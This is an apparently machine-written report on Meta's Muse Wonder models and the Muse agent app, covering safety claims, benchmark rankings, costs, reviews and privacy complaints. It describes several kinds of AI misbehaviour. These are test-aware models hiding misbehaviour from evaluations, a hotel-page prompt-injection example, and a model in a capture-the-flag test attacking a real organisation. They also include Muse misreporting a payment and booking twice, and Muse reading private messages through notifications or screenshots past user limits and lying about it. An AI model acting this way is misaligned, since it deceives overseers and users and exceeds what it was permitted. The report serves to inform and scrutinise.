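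At launch Meta called Muse Wonder "our most aligned model to date". The comparison is only with its own earlier models, and it is hard to verify if the models know when someone is testing them. Apollo Research had found that the first Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *m* in ordinary use but behaves well whenever it recognises a test, which it does in a share *a* of cases. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be

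(1 − *a*) × *m*.

If *a* is 60%, a true rate of 5% will look like 2%. A new model could also appear better aligned than the last one only because it recognises more tests. Meta lists evaluation awareness among the abilities that could lead to loss of control. To support the claim about Muse Wonder, Meta would need to publish how often the model recognised the alignment tests.

### Safeguards for agents

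Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection because they read text written by strangers. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, hoping the model will follow them. For example, a hotel's page could contain invisible instructions to forward the user's latest emails. The model receives the user's request and the hotel's text as tokens in the same context window, so it has to learn which instructions to follow.

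Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* acknowledged that the first Muse Spark was vulnerable to prompt injection and jailbreaks when it worked as an agent. In the framework, Meta describes an additional defence called LlamaFirewall, which uses classifiers to scan incoming text and checks the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Even a low failure rate matters at Meta's scale. If 10 million agents each encountered one injection a year and one in a thousand succeeded, there would be 10,000 successful attacks a year.

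Pogorelec reports that Meta trained the new models not to share private information without permission. The card for Muse Glimmer gives more detail about Meta's approach in August. Meta trained that model to resist hidden instructions, confirm irreversible actions and limit the data it uses. Its privacy training draws on "contextual integrity", the idea that whether information may be shared depends on the setting. For example, an agent booking a medical appointment may tell the clinic about the user's allergy, but shouldn't mention it to the user's employer. Meta probably used similar methods for Muse Wonder two months later.

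Meta trained Muse Wonder to check in before important actions, but also recommends that a person confirm anything irreversible. Companies that use the API have to build that confirmation step themselves. The Muse app has its own safeguards outside the model, which *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explained when the app launched on Muse Spark.

### The August 2026 testing incident

On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, according to a letter to Zuckerberg from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Muse Wonder came out two months later and was not involved.

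The model was taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Irregular had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. The model then exploited a security flaw in the systems of an unrelated organisation, which Meta did not name. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents.

The senator's letter describes the model as having acted "without specific tasking direction". This needs some qualification, because a capture-the-flag exercise instructs a model to break into something. Muse Spark 1.1 also did not have to defeat a barrier to reach the internet. But it attacked a real organisation instead of the practice target, and neither Meta nor Irregular stopped it in time. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company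 Luta Security, said she was surprised that the AI companies had not been watching such tests in real time.

The incident also exposed a gap in the framework. Less than a month earlier, Meta had rated Muse Spark 1.1 moderate or lower for loss of control, a rating that covers the ability to evaluate and monitor a model. Meta lists containment failures, in which a model gets past the boundaries set for it, separately, among threats that need more research before it can rate them. A model can therefore receive a reassuring rating without Meta having measured the risk of a containment failure, which is what came closest to happening in this incident.

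The senator asked Meta for a timeline, the full transcripts, and an explanation of whether it had weakened the model's safeguards for the test, all by 7 September. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts. Under its framework, Meta would also update a model's safety report after a major incident.

### The missing safety report

When Meta released Muse Wonder, it said a full report with more safety evaluations would be available "soon". As of 6 December 2026, nearly eight weeks later, web and news searches found no such report.

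Meta had been quicker to report on earlier models. The full report on Muse Spark 1.1 has the same date as that model's release, and Meta announced a report on the first Muse Spark on launch day. Meta also assessed Muse Spark's Contemplating mode, and concluded in its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* that running several agents together did not change the model's risk thresholds.

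The framework commits Meta to publishing a report for each frontier release "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline. The model card meets part of that commitment, but developers have been building on Muse Wonder since October. In November, Meta also released models trained with Muse Wonder's help to all users of Muse and Meta AI. A report published after such wide use can still inform later decisions, but it is too late to help people decide whether to trust the first version.

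The fuller report should also show how much outsiders checked. Meta promises in the framework to describe the time, resources and access it gave external evaluators, and it said in the April announcement that its reports would cover "where our evaluations fell short". For the earlier models, Apollo examined a nearly finished Muse Spark and Irregular ran cybersecurity tests on Muse Spark 1.1.

Independent researchers can try to get harmful answers from Muse Wonder through the API, and from Muse Wonder Full through Muse Code. These tests measure the model and its safeguards together. Only Meta can switch the safeguards off, so outsiders can't check the chemical and biological finding unless Meta gives them special access.

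## Independent tests from October to December 2026

Outsiders can test the two models' capabilities much more easily than their safety. The main outside measure is the Intelligence Index, a composite score from Artificial Analysis that Meta also included in its launch table. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gave the ranking on the day after the release. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, Muse Wonder Full and Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed with 56, and GPT-6 Astra had 53. Muse Wonder scored 52.

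Two weeks later Artificial Analysis revised the index. Muse Wonder's score dropped to 44, which put it 14 points behind Opus 5.5 instead of 6, although neither model had changed.

### How Artificial Analysis builds the index

The index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis runs a model on several tests, puts the results on a common scale and calculates

index = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ,

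where *s* is the score on each test, *w* is its weight and the weights add up to 1. Version 5 has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The tests range from 40 physics problems to 3,000 factual questions. The firm runs most of the smaller ones three or five times per model to reduce the effect of luck.

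Most results are percentages. The exception is AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long office projects and rates them by comparing their work in pairs. Such ratings can shift whenever a new model is added, so Artificial Analysis freezes the ratings it uses in the totals, as the researcher Sebastian Raschka explains.

The index has two advantages over Meta's own table. Artificial Analysis runs several of the agent tests in its own harness, Stirrup, so every model gets the same tools on those tests, though this may put models tuned for Muse Code at a slight disadvantage. It also relies heavily on tests whose questions or answers are private, so developers can't train on them.

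The index is mainly in English and text-based, so Muse Wonder's ability to take in images, video and audio has very little effect on its score. Artificial Analysis tests image skills separately, for example with *VIALS-AA* (2026), which has 161 tasks on scientific images. Gemini 4 Carbon led that test in November with 64%.

### Why scores from different versions don't compare

At max effort, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on 2 September, when Artificial Analysis placed it behind only Anthropic's Fable and Opus models. It scored 48 on the 7 September version and 37 in late November.

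The first drop came from harder tests. Under the weights Artificial Analysis (2026) set in June, Terminal-Bench 2.1 made up 16% of the index and GPQA Diamond, a science test, made up 6%. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 86% and 94% on them respectively, which gave it about 19 of its 62 points. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond as "saturated", meaning that the leading models all score so highly that the test hardly separates them. It added GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, on which the best model then scored 33.2%. Three days later it replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with a harder edition.

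Rival models' scores fell about as much, with Claude Fable 5.1 dropping from 66 to 53 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 61 to 47. A lower score on a newer version of the test therefore doesn't mean a model is weaker, and only the ranks and gaps within one version are informative.

On version 4.3, the one in use in October, Muse Wonder Full scored 56 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48. Muse Spark 1.3's score of 62 comes from a different version, so comparing it with Full's 56 would wrongly suggest that Meta's models had got worse.

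Minor revisions can also change scores noticeably. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated a banking test and replaced the models that grade three other tests. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Muse Wonder Full led GPT-6 Astra by only 3 points in October, which is weak evidence that it is the better model.

### What version 5 changed

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 on 27 October and called it the biggest upgrade since January. The table compares the version 5 weights with the version 4.3 weights that Artificial Analysis published in September.

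| Test | What it measures | Private questions or answers | Weight in 4.3 | Weight in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | Yes | 15% | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Business workflows across several apps | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning over long documents | No | 10% | 5% |
| GDPval-AA | Professional tasks | No | 10% | removed |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | Yes | – | 15% |
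| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a terminal | No | 10% | 10% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | No | 10% | removed |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research in a terminal | No | – | 15% |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | Yes | 10% | 10%, harder set |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge and admitting ignorance | Yes | 15% | 15%, revised |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult expert questions | No | 10% | 10%, refined set |
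| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long texts | No | 5% | removed |

The private share rose from 45% to 60%. The two new tests together took over 30% of the weight, and both are strict. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept the agent's change, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. A Terminal-Bench-Science task counts only if the agent's work passes every test. Artificial Analysis also made CritPt harder by dropping the 30 of its 70 questions that seven frontier models had solved on all five attempts.

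Here is how the scores changed. The version 5 figures for the two older Meta models come from pages the firm published in November.

| Model (max effort where stated) | Version 4.3 | Version 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | at most 50 | at least −6 |
| Muse Wonder | 52 | 44 | −8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 | 37 | −11 |

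The announcement's text doesn't give a total for Muse Wonder Full, but Full can't have scored more than 50, because models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the first five places and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Full presumably scored at least 44, which was Muse Wonder's total. If Full kept its 4-point lead over Muse Wonder from October, it scored about 48.

Full came first on one of the nine tests, GDP.pdf, with 33%, which adds 0.05 × 33 = 1.65 points to its index total. Its lead accounts for almost none of that, because GPT-6 Astra had already scored 33.2% on the test in September. If Astra's score hasn't changed, Full is ahead by at most 0.3 points on the test, or 0.015 on the index.

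A model that scores 33% on GDP.pdf may still meet most of the grading criteria, because an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for its task. The test has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would pass about a third of the tasks.

### Why Muse Wonder lost ground

After Llama 4, the obvious suspicion is that Meta tuned its models to public tests and lost ground when Artificial Analysis relied more on private ones. Some evidence fits that suspicion. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 two weeks after Muse Wonder came out, so Meta can't have trained the model on that edition. The scores of Muse Ember, a small and very cheap model that Meta released in November, also fit. It beats Claude Haiku 5.5 by 8.1 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks are public, but trails it by 7.7 on FrontierCode.

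But Meta's models haven't generally done badly on private tests. The private share of the index rose from 20% to 45% in early September, far more than it did in October, yet Muse Spark 1.3 only went from 4 points behind Fable 5.1 to 5, and it stayed one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench-AA, which uses a private set of 657 tasks, Muse Wonder scores about 68%, level with GPT-6 Astra.

Open-weight models had the same trouble as Muse Wonder. The gap between the best of them and the leader grew from 3 points to 12 with version 5. It is widest on the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam and on Terminal-Bench-Science, which are not private but demand a lot of expert knowledge and scientific skill. This suggests that the subject of the new tests mattered more than their secrecy. Similarly, Ember's poor result on FrontierCode may reflect what that test measures, since code can pass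 every automatic check and still be too clumsy for a maintainer to accept.

GPT-6 Astra gained 4 points while Muse Wonder lost 8, partly because the two models have different strengths. Astra leads on Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, which together make up a quarter of the new index. Meta had concentrated on office work and agents, but Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks on which Muse Spark 1.3 had done well.

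The harder versions of the older tests probably contributed to the 8-point increase in Opus 5.5's lead over Muse Wonder. The two new tests carry 30% of the weight, so for them to explain the whole increase, Opus 5.5's average lead would have to be about 27 points larger on them than on the material they replaced (8 / 0.30 ≈ 27). That is possible, but it is a large difference. For comparison, Opus 5.5 beats Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science.

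Version 5 spreads models' scores further apart, which explains part of the change. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its lowest and highest effort grew from 20 points to 29, and GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 10 to 20. If Muse Wonder's original 6-point gap had grown by the same factors, it would be 9 to 12 points. On this rough estimate, only 2 to 5 of the 14 points need an explanation specific to Muse Wonder.

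Muse Wonder's lead over Muse Spark 1.3 also grew, from 4 points to 7. If Meta had produced the new model's gains mainly by tuning it to public tests, that lead should have shrunk. The larger lead is some independent support for Meta's claim that Muse Wonder is broader than its predecessor, though stretching could account for much of the increase. The fall is therefore most likely due to the combination of harder tests and more science, though the evidence can't rule out some overfitting in coding.

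### Cost per task

Artificial Analysis also reports its average cost per index task. These are the figures for version 5, all at max effort.

| Model | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | $1.27 |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | $2.39 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | $0.41 |

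Muse Wonder does badly in this table. GPT-6 Astra scores 13 points higher and costs less, and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 11 points higher at less than a fifth of the cost. On these numbers, there is no reason to choose Muse Wonder as a general-purpose model, although a particular job may well suit it better than the average task.

Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder have the same token prices, but Opus 5.5 costs 44% more per task, so it must use more tokens. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that cost per task, not cost per token, determines how companies price their models.

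Muse Spark shows the same effect within one product line. Version 1.3 at its xhigh setting cost $0.55 per task in September, compared with $0.40 for version 1.2, though Meta hadn't changed its token prices. The newer model used about 57% more input tokens on agent tests but only 8% more output tokens. It was still the cheapest model then with a score of 59 or more.

The effort setting can matter more than the choice of model. At low effort, Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 per task, a tenth of its cost at max effort, but its score drops from 58 to 35. Costs also change with the version of the index. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task on version 4.3 and nearly twice that on version 5, so a figure from September can't be compared with one from November. Muse Wonder Full has no token price, so a comparable cost can't be calculated for it.

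Muse Ember is the only Meta model with a clear cost advantage. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) lists its prices as $0.10 per million input tokens, $0.004 for cached input and $0.50 for output. Muse Wonder costs 40 times as much for input and output, and 50 times as much for cached input. It also costs about 50 times as much per task, so the two models must use similar numbers of tokens, and nearly all of the saving comes from Muse Ember's lower token prices.

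Ember's prices for new input and output match those of Claude Haiku 5.5, but it costs a third as much per task. Its cached input is 60% cheaper, and cached input makes up most of the cost of the firm's agent tests. Ember also writes about a third as many output tokens.

Ember and Muse Wonder both score about 68% on AutomationBench-AA, so a company that wants to automate routine steps across its business software should probably try Ember first. Muse Wonder's 8-point lead on the index comes from other kinds of task.

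### Hallucination, speed and coding agents

The firm's articles on version 5 and on Muse Ember don't include a hallucination rate, a speed or a coding-agent score for Muse Wonder. The closest evidence comes from Meta's other models.

Artificial Analysis measures hallucination with AA-Omniscience, which asks difficult factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. The hallucination rate is

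wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers),

or how often the model answers wrongly when it doesn't get the question right. A model can lower this rate by knowing when to decline, even if it learns nothing new.

Meta's models have repeatedly done this. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 38% for Muse Spark 1.1 to 28% for Muse Spark 1.2, while accuracy fell from 41% to 38%. Muse Spark 1.2 attempted only 67% of the questions, and Muse Spark 1.3 declined to answer even more often.

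Muse Ember declines most often, at 64% of the questions. Its hallucination rate is 17.4%, half that of Claude Haiku 5.5, but its accuracy is only 21.1%, against Haiku's 34.7%. Out of 100 questions, Ember gets about 21 right and 14 wrong, and Haiku gets about 35 right and 23 wrong. When they do answer, both models are wrong roughly 40% of the time.

Declining to answer is still useful in an agent, which can then look up the fact, but it helps less when someone asks a question and the model has no search tool. Muse Wonder may behave similarly, though it probably also has more factual knowledge if it comes from a larger pretraining run, as Zuckerberg's account suggests.

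Artificial Analysis found that Muse Spark 1.3 took 15.3 minutes per index task at max effort, compared with a median of 12.7 minutes for similar models. It generated 123 million output tokens over the whole index, nearly twice the median. Answers took about 30 seconds to start at max effort and about 10 seconds at xhigh. These results don't apply directly to Muse Wonder, which may be a much larger model.

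Artificial Analysis's separate Coding Agent Index tests a model together with a coding tool. Ember scored 46 in Muse Code, ahead of Haiku 5.5 in Claude Code at 37 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in Codex at 31. Ember still trailed Haiku on FrontierCode here, despite running in Meta's own harness, so Stirrup does not explain its weakness on that test.

The two larger models' results on the public SWE-Marathon leaderboard and on Surge AI's tax assignments are similarly mixed.

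### The ranking in early December

On 28 October, a day after version 5 appeared, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place while open only to selected users. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that it scored nine points above Gemini 4 Argon, which implies a score of about 59.

Three more releases followed in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Artificial Analysis ranked it first at its highest setting in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (2026). On 17 November the firm ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A day later, it ranked Gemini 4 Neon third in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

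Those three models still led at the start of December. If Carbon's score has not changed, each scores about 59 or higher, at least 15 points above Muse Wonder and 9 above Muse Wonder Full. These gaps are approximate because Artificial Analysis has since updated the index to version 5.0.2, and small revisions can shift a score by a point or two.

Full is tenth at best, because the four newest models and the five from Anthropic and OpenAI that led in October are known to be ahead of it. Muse Wonder also trails Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is twelfth at best. Full was joint second on 13 October. The change of version moved it down to sixth or lower in a single day, and the new releases moved it down another four places.

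## Hands-on tests of Muse and Muse Code

These rankings are of little use to someone deciding whether to let Muse book a hotel. Journalists' trials are more relevant. However, the most detailed ones, including those published around 12 October, took place while the app still ran on Muse Spark, which *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) named as the app's model in September.

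### Gizmodo's holiday-travel test

On the morning of the release, Wright (2026) described in the Gizmodo article *I Asked Muse to Help Me Book My Holiday Travel* how he had tried Muse's free plan on three chores. He connected Muse to his personal Gmail and Google Calendar accounts.

Wright and his girlfriend were going to a play that evening, so he asked Muse to find them somewhere affordable to eat in Midtown Manhattan at 6 pm. Muse suggested a Mediterranean place. He told Muse to make the reservation and add it to his calendar, and Muse promptly did both. Then he opened the menu on his laptop and found prices well above the budget he had given. After more back-and-forth, he got tired of Muse's slow replies and decided to walk into one of his favourite restaurants instead.

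Next he wanted airlines to pay for the Lyft rides he had taken home after badly delayed flights. He gave Muse screenshots of the receipts and the flight details, and it wrote decent emails, "courteous, but firm". But it buried a note in one draft saying that the airlines didn't accept refund requests by email and that he would have to paste the text into their websites. He filled in the forms himself, using Muse's wording.

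The main task was booking flights for the holidays. Muse suggested itineraries over a long conversation, and Wright had to keep scrolling back to remember them. He estimated that on Expedia he could have compared flights and reached the checkout in about twenty minutes, but Muse told him it couldn't connect to that site directly. The flights seemed likely to cost more than $1,000, so he tried to check whether he had United Airlines miles to use. United prohibits bots, and when Muse meets such an obstacle, it asks the user to take over its browser. Wright entered his login details, but United's site rejected them, and he finished the job without Muse.

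### Muse's errors and the websites' barriers

Suggesting the restaurant was Muse's own mistake. Wright had stated a budget and the menu was online, so Muse could have checked the prices first. Muse asked for Wright's approval and he gave it, but approval only protects users if the agent shows them the relevant facts, in this case the prices.

Muse is only partly to blame for the problems with the refund job. It can't make an airline accept email, but it hid the fact Wright most needed. Muse has a browser and could in principle have filled in the forms, but Wright doesn't say whether he asked it to or whether the airlines' sites would have allowed it.

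The main obstacle with United was the website. Wright notes that many other companies have similar policies, and that Amazon banned Muse from its online store in September. Some sites also use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from software. Companies have commercial reasons to keep agents out, since agents skip the advertisements and extras that earn a shop money when people browse.

The failed login is harder to explain, because a person typed the details. Muse's browser runs on a virtual machine in one of Meta's data centres, so United's site would have received the login from an unfamiliar computer there, which many sites treat as a sign of a bot. That probably caused the failure, although an ordinary login fault would look the same to Wright. If the site did block the login for that reason, neither letting the user take over the browser nor using a better model would help, because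 the login would still come from Meta's machine. Meta would need agreements with the websites, or a browser that runs on the user's own device.

Wright's complaint about scrolling through flight options concerns the design of the app. MBI Deep Dives' *First Impression of Muse*, from September, describes a similar experience with a search for places to stay. Muse produced a long block of text, and the analyst could accept its suggestion or click through every option. He doubted that many people would accept the suggestion, or that clicking through the options saved much time over using Airbnb's own app. Meta could fix much of this by showing the options side by side, as travel sites do.

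A September test by The Information involved a worse error, according to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026). Le Fil IA publishes AI-written summaries that no person reads before publication, so the details may be wrong. In its account, a journalist asked Muse to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica. Muse reported that the transaction had failed and that it hadn't charged his card, but the payment had gone through. When he showed it a screenshot of the charge, Muse produced a confirmation number. It had booked the stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one booking to spare him a further $408 plus taxes.

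A user can easily spot an overpriced restaurant, but after a false report about a payment, they can't rely on anything the agent says it has done. The summary doesn't explain the second booking. A likely cause is that Muse tried again after wrongly concluding that the first attempt had failed. Payments can succeed even when the confirmation page doesn't load, so an agent should look for an existing booking before retrying. This check becomes more important as Meta trains its models to keep going after setbacks.

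### Android Authority's week with Muse

Stephen Radochia of Android Authority had a much better experience. For *I tried Meta Muse for a week* (6 October 2026), he also used the free plan and gave Muse three ongoing jobs.

The first was a personal news feed. Every couple of hours Muse searched for top stories on his interests, and after a few messages about what he wanted, it sent a varied list. The second was a twice-daily search of eBay for vintage electronics. At first it returned items that were in bad condition or not quite what he collected. He told Muse to include only items that were new in the box or in excellent condition, to sort by newest and to show only listings with a Buy It Now option. After that it "worked perfectly" and saved him about 30 minutes of searching a night.

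For the third job, he connected his Gmail account and had Muse look for product offers among the many emails he gets from public relations agencies. It found an important one that he had missed. It also kept track of whether he had replied and what the agencies sent back.

The two reviewers probably disagree mainly because they tested different kinds of work. Radochia gave Muse recurring jobs that involved finding and sorting information. When Muse picked a bad listing, he lost nothing and could correct the instruction before the next search. Wright's restaurant task had to be done right the first time, and his flight task depended on companies that didn't want Muse on their sites. Radochia was still unsure about letting an AI buy things for him.

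Two Tom's Guide articles fit this pattern. In *I tried turning Meta’s Muse AI into my personal shopper*, from September, only three of seven prompts worked. *I used Muse to automate 10 tasks, from reminders to trip alerts*, published by early October, was enthusiastic.

Radochia's jobs used about 6% of his weekly allowance a day. *Meta's Muse Let Me Waste a Mind-Boggling Amount of Free Compute* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg set the free allowance at 100 million tokens a week at launch. If that limit still applied, Radochia used about 42 million tokens a week. These would cost at least $8.40 at Muse Wonder's API prices, assuming they were all cached input, the cheapest kind. That is consistent with cost being the reason Meta started with subscribers.

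### Reviews of the Muse app in November

Android Authority published a second test on 14 November. In *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, Radochia (2026), still on Muse's free plan, compared Muse with OpenAI's rival agents, which then required a ChatGPT subscription starting at $100 a month. Both products did the eBay and email jobs equally well. For a drive to Florida, Muse chose hotels within his budget and planned stops along the way, while the OpenAI agent did "a decent job" with a somewhat different plan.

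Radochia found the OpenAI agent more versatile, partly because it knew about his existing ChatGPT conversations and could manage his coding projects. He decided to stay with Muse for now, partly because of price. He still wouldn't trust Muse to complete a booking. It took him to the hotels' reservation pages, and he made the bookings himself.

*Extended musings on Meta Muse* (Bell, 2026), published in the design magazine Wallpaper on 28 November, is a less enthusiastic account. Bell had used the app for a couple of weeks, and described a general consensus that Muse can intrude on conversations, defer too much to the user and create busywork out of tasks that didn't exist before. Radochia liked the section of the app in which Muse suggests new tasks. Both reactions are plausible, because a suggestion only saves time if the user wanted the task done.

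None of these reviewers names the model, but all users got Meta's specialised models on 6 November, so the dates allow a reasonable guess.

| Published | Reviewer | Plan | Model in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | The Information, summarised by Le Fil IA | Not stated | Muse Spark |
| September | MBI Deep Dives | Not stated | Muse Spark |
| 6 October | Radochia | Free | Muse Spark |
| 12 October | Wright | Free | Muse Spark |
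| 14 November | Radochia | Free | Muse Spark, a November model or both |
| 28 November | Bell | Not stated | Probably a November model |

As of early December, no reviewer seems to have published a test of the app that identifies Muse Wonder as its model. Radochia's Florida plan kept to a budget and Wright's restaurant didn't, but one success and one failure on different tasks can't show that the newer models are better.

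### Muse Code with Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full

Tests in Muse Code can be more precise because users can choose the model there. For its guide of 12 October, The Rundown ran standard Muse Wonder at high effort in version 1.4.6. It asked the model to plan a fictional workshop with 24 participants, a room booked from 9 am to noon and six activities that the model wasn't allowed to shorten or split. The activities added up to exactly 180 minutes, so the schedule had no slack. A second prompt changed the attendance, and a third made the original plan impossible, so a useful answer had to explain the conflict and ask what could change.

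Muse Wonder passed The Rundown's checks on all three prompts, which slightly supports Meta's claim that the model stops to ask when it should. But the model used no tools, and all three prompts were in one conversation. The exercise also didn't test programming, and The Rundown warns that it doesn't measure memory across conversations or performance on tasks that last for hours.

On 16 October, Le Recul compared Muse Wonder Full with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for programming, using early reports on Full rather than its own tests. One source, the site Kingy.ai, paid for a Muse Code subscription and tried Full on small real projects from the day of release. Kingy.ai tested Sonnet 5.5 through Anthropic's API, so its results don't compare Muse Code with Claude Code.

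Le Recul also read nearly a thousand comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News, 380 of them about Muse Wonder. Most people who said they had tried "Muse Wonder" had used that model rather than Full, and several regretted it. Le Recul found no public test that directly compared Full with Sonnet 5.5.

The best figures on time come from Artificial Analysis, which ran Muse Wonder Full and Sonnet 5.5 each in its own company's coding tool. They scored almost the same, at 68.4 and 68.0, but Full took an average of 29 minutes per task and Sonnet 5.5 took 87. These were benchmark tasks, so the difference may not be the same on a programmer's own project.

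In August, eesel AI's *Meta Muse Code review* examined about 220 comments on the launch of Muse Code, which then ran Muse Spark 1.2, and found no side-by-side test against Claude Code or Codex on a real project. No named developer or established outlet seems to have published such a test with Muse Wonder or Muse Wonder Full by early December.

A useful comparison would give each tool the same request on the same version of the same project, repeat the job several times and record how often a person had to step in. Full has no price per token, so a tester would have to estimate a job's cost from the share of the plan it used. A job that took 2% of a month's allowance on the $50 plan would cost $1. This method would have given misleading results in the first days, when Muse Code was using up subscribers' quotas abnormally fast. Le Recul dates the fix to 13 October.

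### Failure rates, memory and persistence

These accounts are good evidence that Muse can miss a stated budget, bury an important message and, if the hotel story is right, misreport a payment, but they can't show how often these failures happen. Three successes in seven shopping prompts is a rate of 43%, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 82%. Even ten successes in ten automated tasks would leave wide uncertainty, because an agent that succeeds 74% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.74^10) of succeeding ten times in a row.

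These calculations also assume that the tasks are a random sample of what people ask for, but reviewers choose them, and people who distrust the product may never test it. Radochia's colleague Grush (2026), in *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse*, declined to use it, partly because giving an agent more control creates more chances for mistakes. People may also have produced some of the results attributed to the model. *Meta’s Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* (Pearl, 2026) describes a Reuters report that Meta had tested passing some phone tasks to people.

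Radochia's experience with Muse's memory is the most encouraging. Muse kept applying his eBay preferences and remembered which emails he had answered. But software can apply such preferences by inserting a standing instruction into every run of a task. None of the reviewers describes Muse bringing up an old remark unprompted, which is the harder part of Active Memory. Muse's failure to follow Wright's budget may not have been a memory failure, since it could have remembered the figure but not checked the menu.

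The evidence on persistence is also thin. Radochia's searches continued for weeks, but each was a short job, so they mostly show that Muse's scheduling works. Muse met real setbacks with Wright's flights and handed the browser back to him. That was the right decision with United, because continuing to look for a way in would have broken the site's rules. A more persistent agent would, however, have offered to fill in the refund forms.

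Most of these tests predate the models Meta's claims describe, so the failures don't refute those claims. Repeating Wright's three chores in the current app would be a simple check. A newer model might well get the restaurant and the refunds right, but United's website would presumably still block it.

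## Privacy and security concerns about the Muse agent

Before Muse Wonder came out on 12 October, some users accused the Muse app of reading their personal messages without permission. Meta disputes this. Wang said some of them had given permission earlier in a conversation and may have forgotten. The app was still running on Muse Spark at the time, so the first complaints do not involve Muse Wonder.

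### The complaints about messages

On 17 September Meta released a Mac version of Muse that can open local files, Messages, Notes and Calendar with the user's permission (Columbus, 2026, *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*). Within two weeks Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc., wrote that Muse had read his private messages without being asked. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Muse then lied about what it was doing. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) reports that Muse also uploaded old and new messages to Meta's cloud, even when explicitly told not to.

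Some Meta employees had similar complaints, Paul (2026) reported for Reuters in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. One wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default.

Muse did not need to break Signal's encryption to do this. Signal protects a message as it travels between devices, but the receiving phone has to decrypt the message to display it. Any app with permission to read notifications can then see the text.

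Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, to reproduce the problem. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on several operating systems. On an Android phone it took the text from notifications, and on an Apple laptop it used screenshots and the accessibility tools meant for people with disabilities. In both cases it bypassed Connector, the tool that lets users choose which services Muse may use. Because the testers asked Muse to read the messages, the test doesn't show how often it does so unprompted.

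Meta called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can open other apps only with explicit permission. Meta also said that Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications, and that Mac users must grant accessibility and screen recording permissions, then confirm the choice on a settings screen (Ma, 2026, *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*).

Both sides could be telling the truth, because people give Muse permission in several places. They connect individual services in the app and approve individual actions in conversation. The phone or computer also has its own, much broader settings, which can let an app read every notification or see the whole screen. Someone who allowed screen recording but never connected Signal can honestly say they didn't give Muse access to Signal, while Meta can point to the screen recording setting as permission.

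Meta's reply is still a weak defence. A user who leaves Signal unconnected has made a fairly clear choice, and Muse should not access their messages another way. European Union law requires consent to be specific and informed when a company relies on it to process personal data. A general permission to read notifications would probably not meet that standard for private messages.

Muse's workaround also resembles the persistence Meta trains for. An agent that learns to try another route when one fails may treat a missing connection as an obstacle, even when the user meant it as a limit.

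Three records would help to show whether Wang is right about a particular user:

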